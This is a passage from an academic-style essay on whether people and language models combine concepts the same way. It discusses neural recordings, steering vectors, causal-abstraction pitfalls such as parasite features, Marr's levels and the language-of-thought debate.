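where a is the weight of the earlier word. These weights correlated with the attention weights that a language model gives to the same words. An attention head does something similar, but it multiplies the earlier word's vector by a matrix first. The study is the closest parallel so far between combination in the brain and in language models, though it fitted the formula to ordinary speech and didn't test whether it explains how people interpret new phrases.

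Other recordings suggest that some neurons' responses hardly change with context. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues used two stories about the same person or place. Context had little effect on nearly all the neurons that responded to that person or place (97% while people were learning the stories). This doesn't necessarily conflict with a weighted sum, because other neurons could carry the context.

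*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) reports that largely separate neurons respond to pictures and to their contexts. In 16 patients who compared pictures in different contexts, 597 of the 3,109 recorded neurons responded to particular pictures, 200 responded to the context, and only 50 responded to specific combinations of the two. A neuron that fires only when a particular picture appears in a particular context computes a product of two yes-or-no signals, whereas separate neurons for picture and context produce something closer to a sum. Both kinds of coding exist, but the one closer to a sum was much more common in this task. However, seeing a picture in a certain context isn't the same as forming a new concept from two others.

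A conference abstract reports a result even closer to the formula for steering. In *Encoding of Grammatical Case in Human Hippocampus*, Belanger, Franch and colleagues (2025) studied how several hundred neurons respond to changes of grammatical case, such as "he" to "him". They report that the change moves the whole pattern of activity by a consistent amount in a consistent direction, which is the same as adding a fixed vector. They found a similar effect in language models. However, they also call the changes in nouns and pronouns "rotations". Rotation is a different operation, because how far it moves a pattern depends on where the pattern starts. Full results would need to show which description fits better.

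### Matching patterns without changing them

The choice of vectors may affect the results as much as the choice of formula. The re-analysis of four studies used one fixed vector for each word. *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* used recordings from electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus of three people as they listened to a podcast. Language-model vectors, which change with context, fitted these recordings better than fixed word vectors did. *Context free and context-dependent conceptual representation in the brain* found that context-dependent vectors also matched activity in the angular gyrus when people judged two words to be related. CAOSS may therefore have failed in the re-analysis because of its word vectors rather than its formula.

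*Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* predicted brain activity from the updates that BERT's attention heads add, and these worked about as well as the model's full vectors. This moves the comparison closer to the step where the model combines words. But two systems can produce similar patterns by different methods, as *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) points out about measures of how phrases combine.

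The formal match is good for sums, which have the same form as adding concept vectors to activations. The product matches a form of reweighting, but the evidence that the brain uses products is weak. These studies don't test for a behavioural match, because they predict patterns of brain activity instead of judgments. CAOSS predicts people's response times but didn't match their brain recordings, so a model can match behaviour without matching brain activity. There is also no mechanistic match yet, because a correlation with a sum doesn't show that the brain computes one.

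Researchers could check the method by applying it to a language model. They could run representational similarity analysis on the model's activations for "ski jacket" and similar phrases, then intervene on the activations to find out how the model actually combines the words. If the product fit best in the analysis, but swapping activations showed that the model added a vector, the method's results on the brain would be hard to trust.

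In a language model, researchers can replace the contribution of "young" with that of "old" and check whether the answer changes to fit an old man. They have no comparable way to replace one concept with another in a person's brain. Li and Pylkkänen cite a study in which repeated magnetic pulses over the left anterior temporal lobe slowed people's judgments about synonyms. The study shows that disrupting the region affects how people process meaning, but the pulses disturb many neurons at once and can't change "young" while leaving "man" alone.

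## What a shared operation can show about meaning

If people and language models both understood "young man" by adding two vectors, they would share an operation but might still represent young men differently. Inferring a shared representation from a shared operation looks safest if human concepts are vectors, as Piantadosi and colleagues argue.

### The case for concepts as vectors

People use concepts in ways that seem to require different kinds of representation. Typicality suggests points in a space, definitions suggest lists of conditions, and knowing how a plane flies suggests something like a small theory. Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors can represent all three. The robin vector can lie closer to the bird vector than the penguin vector does. Vectors can also encode the logic and graphs that a theory needs. A language model can produce a vector for a category that has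 no name, such as things you would take from your home in a fire.

On this view, no vector has a meaning by itself. Its meaning comes from its role in a larger computation, which includes its distances from other vectors and what the system does with it. Piantadosi and colleagues compare this to a computer that has no built-in fractions and stores a/b as the pair (a, b). It adds fractions with the rule

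(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd),

so 1/2 + 1/3 becomes (5, 6). Only the rules make the first number the numerator. Philosophers call this kind of meaning conceptual role. People may likewise know what a postage stamp is mainly through its links to letters, payment and delivery.

Word vectors are a simple example. *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective* (Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli, 2019) gives an illustration in which "physician" and "doctor" never occur together. "Physician" occurs 4, 5 and 3 times with "patient", "hospital" and "medicine", and "doctor" occurs 10, 10 and 7 times with them. The cosine similarity of the two lists of counts is 0.995, so the words are near-synonyms in this model because they relate to other words in the same way.

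If concepts are vectors, we would expect a psychological formula to match an activation operation, because people and AI models would be solving the same problem with the same kind of representation. Piantadosi and colleagues admit that no existing model captures everything people do with concepts. They also point out that two of their main examples conflict, because many systems for binding need vectors that are nearly at right angles, while similarity requires related concepts to have similar vectors. They suggest that each task might use its own projection of a shared vector, but they leave the details to future work.

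### How easily a formula can match

The fractions example also shows why a match can be easy to get. Piantadosi and colleagues call the example a case of Church encoding, which means using the operations of one system to reproduce the behaviour of another. Some simple systems, such as grids of cells that switch on and off by local rules, can reproduce any computation. If vectors with suitable operations can do this too, they can reproduce both a psychologist's theory of how concepts combine and competing theories.

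The encoding can even determine which operation appears to match. For "sports which are games", the geometric mean fitted people's judgments better than the average did. Suppose a model stores the base-10 logarithm of each membership and combines two concepts by averaging these logarithms. For memberships of 0.9 and 0.4, the logarithms are about −0.05 and −0.40. Their average is about −0.22, which is the logarithm of 0.6, the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.4. A researcher who mistook the stored numbers for memberships would conclude that the model averages memberships and people don't, when the geometric mean in fact describes both.

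*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this point for causal abstraction, the method that matches parts of a network to the variables of a simpler algorithm. If researchers may use any function to translate activations into variables, they can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The paper also demonstrates this on a task in which a model must work out who received something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With a flexible enough translation, swaps between inputs had the predicted effect 100% of the time in language models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the translation must have supplied the algorithm.

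One response is to allow only simple translations. The proof doesn't cover linear translations, and the experiments suggest that simplicity is informative, because the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler during training. A match through one fixed linear map is therefore much better evidence than a match through a large trained network. But growing evidence suggests that models encode some information nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

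### Operations that depend on the axes

Even with linear maps, researchers have to choose axes for the activation space. Some operations give the same result whatever they choose. If M is any invertible linear change of axes, then

M(a + b) = Ma + Mb,

so it makes no difference whether we add before or after the change. Multiplying entry by entry is different. The product of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0, 0), and rotating (0, 0) leaves it where it is. But if we first rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and their product is (−0.5, 0.5).

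| Operation | Same result after a rotation? | Same result after stretching one axis? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or averaging | Yes | Yes |
| Tensor product | Yes, if rows and columns change too | Yes, if rows and columns change too |
| Projecting one vector out of another | Yes | Not in general |
| Entry-by-entry product | Not in general | Not in general |

Saying that a system multiplies two concepts entry by entry therefore makes sense only if something fixes the axes. In an artificial binding system, the designer fixes them. Piantadosi and colleagues, for example, store George Washington's birthplace as the product of the vectors for Virginia and Washington. Dividing that product by the vector for Washington, entry by entry, gives back the vector for Virginia. In a neural network, the neurons can fix the axes, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately,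 so products of neuron activations are well defined, unlike products of word2vec vectors.

Addition avoids this problem, but for the same reason it reveals less. Two systems could both add vectors even if one had an axis for redness and the other spread redness over thousands of entries, so a match on addition doesn't show whether they divide the world into the same features.

It would be wrong to conclude that addition is always an empty match, because a network's representations can fail to be sums. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analyse an idealised case with red and blue squares and circles. Each vector has a part for shape, a part for colour and a part that depends on the particular combination, all at right angles. The researchers subtract red circle from red square, and blue circle from blue square. The cosine similarity of the two differences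 is

(1 − ν)/(1 + ν),

where ν is the squared size of the combination part divided by that of the shape part. If the vectors are plain sums, ν is 0 and the cosine is 1. If ν is 0.25, the cosine is 0.6. In an image network that the researchers trained, it levelled off well below 1. They also proved for very wide networks that two standard nonlinear functions make the differences less parallel, and found evidence of this in open models, including Gemma 4.

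So researchers can measure the extent to which a network's representation is a sum. They could estimate ν for sets of phrases such as "wooden spoon", "metal spoon", "wooden chair" and "metal chair". If models combine concepts as people do, ν should be larger where people's associations with "wooden" depend more on the noun.

### Steering as a change of belief

The same formula can also have several interpretations. Adding a vector to an activation can move it from one concept to another, as in "king" to "queen", or tell later layers which relation to apply, as function vectors do. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that it changes the model's beliefs. By a belief they mean the probability that the model implicitly gives to a hypothesis, such as that it should answer like a narcissist.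 Bayes' rule says that

log-odds after the prompt = log-odds before the prompt + evidence from the prompt.

In their account, steering changes a hypothesis's log-odds before the prompt, and examples in the prompt provide the evidence. Suppose the hypothesis starts with a probability of 1%, or log-odds of −4.6. Adding 3 to the log-odds through either steering or examples raises the probability to 17%. Adding 3 through each raises it to 80%.

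The researchers tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. They varied the steering strength and showed the model up to 128 examples. For strengths they had left out when fitting their formula, its predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's. Adding log-odds can produce a sudden change in a steered model's behaviour, like the jump from 17% to 80%, so such a change needn't mean that the model has formed a new concept.

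On this account, adding a red vector makes the model expect red things, which is different from forming the concept of a red apple. A person can expect a story to contain a lot of red without thinking of apples.

The two interpretations could still both be correct. The belief account predicts how often a model behaves in a certain way, but not what happens to the activation at "apple". The experiments also used questions about personas and, in one further task, relabelled sentiments, so they didn't test phrases. Researchers could distinguish the interpretations by adding the red vector only at "apple" in a sentence about an apple and a car. The model should become more likely to call both things red if the vector changes a general expectation, but only the apple if the vector combines red with apple.

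The vector itself is similarly uncertain. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats two vectors as equivalent if they produce the same outputs for every prompt and every strength. To a linear approximation, adding a component that doesn't affect later layers leaves the output unchanged. If only the first entry affects those layers, (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer the model identically, even though their cosine similarity is only about 0.2. A successful steering experiment can't determine which one the model uses. Comparing the angles between steering vectors with people's similarity ratings could therefore be misleading, because the angles may depend on components that have no effect.

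### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Swapping part of an activation between inputs is a stricter test than steering, but it can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no connections to later parts of the model. The subject's gender therefore can't affect the verb, but a swap can make it look as if it does.

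With some invented numbers, let the first entry be the useless gender neuron and the second be grammatical number, where negative means singular. Then "man" is (−3, −1) and "woman" is (3, −1). A researcher looks for gender along a direction halfway between the two axes, u = (0.71, 0.71), and swaps in the value from "woman". The difference between the two values is about 4.24, so the activation becomes

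(−3, −1) + 4.24 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, 2).

The second entry is now positive, so the model writes "the man are". The researcher might conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb, but the swap itself connected two unrelated directions.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found real examples in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition by training linear maps to make swaps succeed. They conclude that a feature must behave correctly under intervention to count as the model's own, but that this isn't enough. The model uses the number direction all the time, so a search for the dormant pathways that worry some researchers could miss the problem.

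Looking at the unmodified model would help. In the example, the second entry is −1 for both "man" and "woman", so gender doesn't normally affect it. The risk is probably highest when researchers train a direction to make the swap succeed, and lower when they compute it from differences between ordinary activations.

A more demanding standard is that an edited activation should equal the one the network would have produced if the input had changed. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) shows that this is possible only if inputs that the network represents identically are still represented identically after the change. Suppose a network receives two numbers and keeps only the first. It can report the first number perfectly, but no edit can reproduce the effect of swapping the two, because the activation doesn't contain the second. Being able to read a property from an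 activation therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can edit it correctly.

Sun tested this on image networks by rotating the colours of objects. Some edits predicted the activations for the recoloured images to within 0.4%. But on some tasks, a single linear map for all starting colours failed, while a map that took the starting colour into account succeeded. Geometric scores were also unreliable, because a random operation could score higher than a correctly fitted one while completely destroying the network's later behaviour.

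An edit can work perfectly without being a step that the network takes. A network processing a picture of a red apple doesn't first represent a green apple and then turn it red. A language model does have to combine information from two words to represent "red apple", so combination could be an operation that the model itself performs. But a map from "green apple" to "red apple" wouldn't show how the model combines the words.

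A failed match can wrongly suggest that the model lacks part of a concept's meaning. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* reports that vectors for mathematical concepts capture how far apart the concepts are, but not which one includes the other. The model itself does represent inclusion. If a vector for "square" doesn't capture that squares are rectangles and not the reverse, the cause may be how the researcher extracted the vector.

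### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis in 1982 that make many of these disputes easier to follow. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes its representations and steps, and the implementation level describes the hardware. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) illustrates the three levels with multiplication.

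| Level | Multiplication | "Red apple" |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Finding the product | Judging how well things fit the phrase |
| Algorithmic | Adding partial products | Moving votes to red, or adding a red vector |
| Implementation | A microchip | Neurons in a brain, or chips in a data centre |

A behavioural match is mainly evidence about what a system computes, which is Marr's computational level. Two calculators can give the same answers by different methods, although their errors may provide clues about the methods. A formal match shows that two descriptions of an algorithm agree, and a mechanistic match shows that a particular system uses that algorithm. The belief account of steering is easiest to read at the computational level, so it can be compatible with several accounts of the vectors. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes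 using Marr's levels to organise research on language models.

Piantadosi and colleagues place their theory at the algorithmic level. They allow that an entry in a concept vector might not correspond to a neuron, so evidence about individual neurons doesn't directly confirm or refute the theory. Piccinini warns against separating algorithms too sharply from the systems that run them. An algorithm can run only on a suitable architecture, such as a processor with a memory, so facts about the brain can rule out some algorithms. For the same reason, a language model's ability to add vectors with thousands of entries isn't enough to show that neurons could do it.

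### The language-of-thought debate

The main alternative to concepts as vectors is that people think in something like a language. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, defend this idea with evidence from perception, infants, animals and social psychology. They list six properties of a language of thought:

- It has separate parts, so it can drop "square" from "pink square object" and keep the rest.
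- Roles are independent of what fills them. John is the same in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- It applies predicates to things, as in "Mary is tall".
- It has logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- People can use its representations for inference automatically, without natural language.
- Its symbols can be abstract. A symbol for a bottle needn't specify a shape or colour.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim that the six properties tend to occur together, not that every language of thought must have them all. They accept that the mind may also use other formats, including ones like neural networks. They object that a tensor product doesn't preserve its original parts, so roles and fillers are no longer independent. In their view, two systems could give the same answers about "dog house" and still differ in an important way, because only one contains separate symbols for dog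 and house.

The objection is weaker against systems that can recover the parts exactly, as tensor products can when the roles are at right angles. It is weaker still against binding IDs, which work with any country. But a system that can recover a part doesn't always use that part separately, so we can't dismiss the objection without evidence about later steps.

Other critics doubt that human thought has the listed properties. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that separate parts, independent roles and logical operators all lead to predictions that fit human thinking poorly. Results such as overextension support this, since a logical AND would prevent it. Defenders can reply that people have the operator but don't always use it, much as Hampton and Jönsson say that people can either merge prototypes or keep them separate.

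In a commentary published with the article, the philosopher David Pereplyotchik asks what would refute the theory, and whether music having only half of the properties would count against the claim that they occur together. Another commentary, *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023), accepts the theory as a sometimes useful abstraction over processes that don't fully meet its requirements. In their reply, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues emphasise the specific questions that experiments still have to answer.

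Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that neural networks undermine an older argument for symbols. People can combine ideas in new ways and learn quickly, which once seemed to require symbols, but networks now do much the same. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that appeared in none of its training sentences. They still give symbols a place at the computational level, partly because networks learn from data that symbolic systems produced, such as language and computer code. At the algorithmic level, they expect networks to provide the better account.

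Systematic behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. *Explainability Through Systematicity* points out that what people think about can have a structure that their thinking lacks. Piccinini argues that neuroscience rules out the classical version of the language-of-thought theory, in which the brain processes digital symbols as a computer does. But he accepts that some brain activity represents things in a language-like way, using nondigital signals. If he is right, evidence that the brain adds vectors wouldn't by itself count against every version of the theory.

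### Evidence that would count

Shared errors are better evidence of a shared method than easy rankings are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model that shares people's method has a 95% chance of ranking a red apple above a lime as an example of "red apple", and a model with some other method has a 90% chance. Finding this ranking barely favours a shared method, because it is only about 1.06 times as likely under one. If an unusual error has a 60% chance under a shared method and a 5% chance otherwise, it is 12 times as likely under a shared method.

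That calculation overstates the evidence if the model learned the error from human text. Griffiths and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that differ enough from the training data and are fair to both people and machines. They propose comparing accuracy, error patterns, response times, uncertainty and verbal explanations. Human errors are hard to match because people often depart from strict rules and differ from each other.

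Researchers should also predict ratings for new phrases with every setting fixed in advance, as in the proposed test with the word "blick", and give rival formulas equal flexibility in fitting the data. If averaging scores 0.80 at predicting human ratings of a hundred new conjunctions and conceptor AND scores 0.79, the experiment supports using vectors in general but hardly distinguishes the two operations.

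The best evidence would connect an operation in the unmodified model with a human error. If a model overextends "sports which are games", for instance, researchers could look for the update that merges the two concepts and weaken only that update. Overextension should then fall while the model's judgments about sports and about games stay the same. Copied answers alone would not easily explain this result, because it would link the error to a particular step. Support for the claim that people use the same step would still depend on how well that step predicts their behaviour and brain activity.

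### Reference and understanding

Even if people and models combine concepts in the same way, their concepts might not refer to the same things. A theory of conceptual role explains meaning through relations inside a system, while reference is a relation between a representation and the world. In 1973, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet whose rivers contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. Someone there could be internally identical to a person on Earth, but their word "water" would refer to the other liquid. If Putnam is right, comparing internal operations cannot settle what a concept refers to.

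Colour is an example of this problem in a vector space. Piantadosi and colleagues describe how people's similarity judgments place colours around a circle, and how GPT-3's judgments produced a similar structure. If the circle were perfectly even, rotating it would leave every distance unchanged, so the distances couldn't determine which point was red. The real colour space is less regular, which could help to match one system's red to another's, but that match wouldn't connect either system's red to red objects.

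A difference in how concepts combine wouldn't rule out shared reference either. People who wrongly think arthritis can occur in muscles can still be thinking about arthritis. Typicality ratings and overextension mostly reveal the information people use when they apply a concept, and two people can disagree about much of it while talking about the same thing. A language model might also inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text, just as someone can refer to a historical figure they know only from books.

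Understanding may require more than either reference or a shared operation. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea responds to the philosopher Sarah Fisher, who points out that language models lack many of the special systems people use for simulation. They don't seem to have a person's sensorimotor representations or map of space. Someone who hears "peeled apple" can imagine how it would feel to hold. If understanding the phrase requires this ability, a text-only model could combine the two concepts exactly as people do and still not fully understand the phrase. If conceptual role is enough, the same match would be strong evidence of understanding, provided the model also drew the inferences people draw, such as that a peeled apple will soon turn brown.
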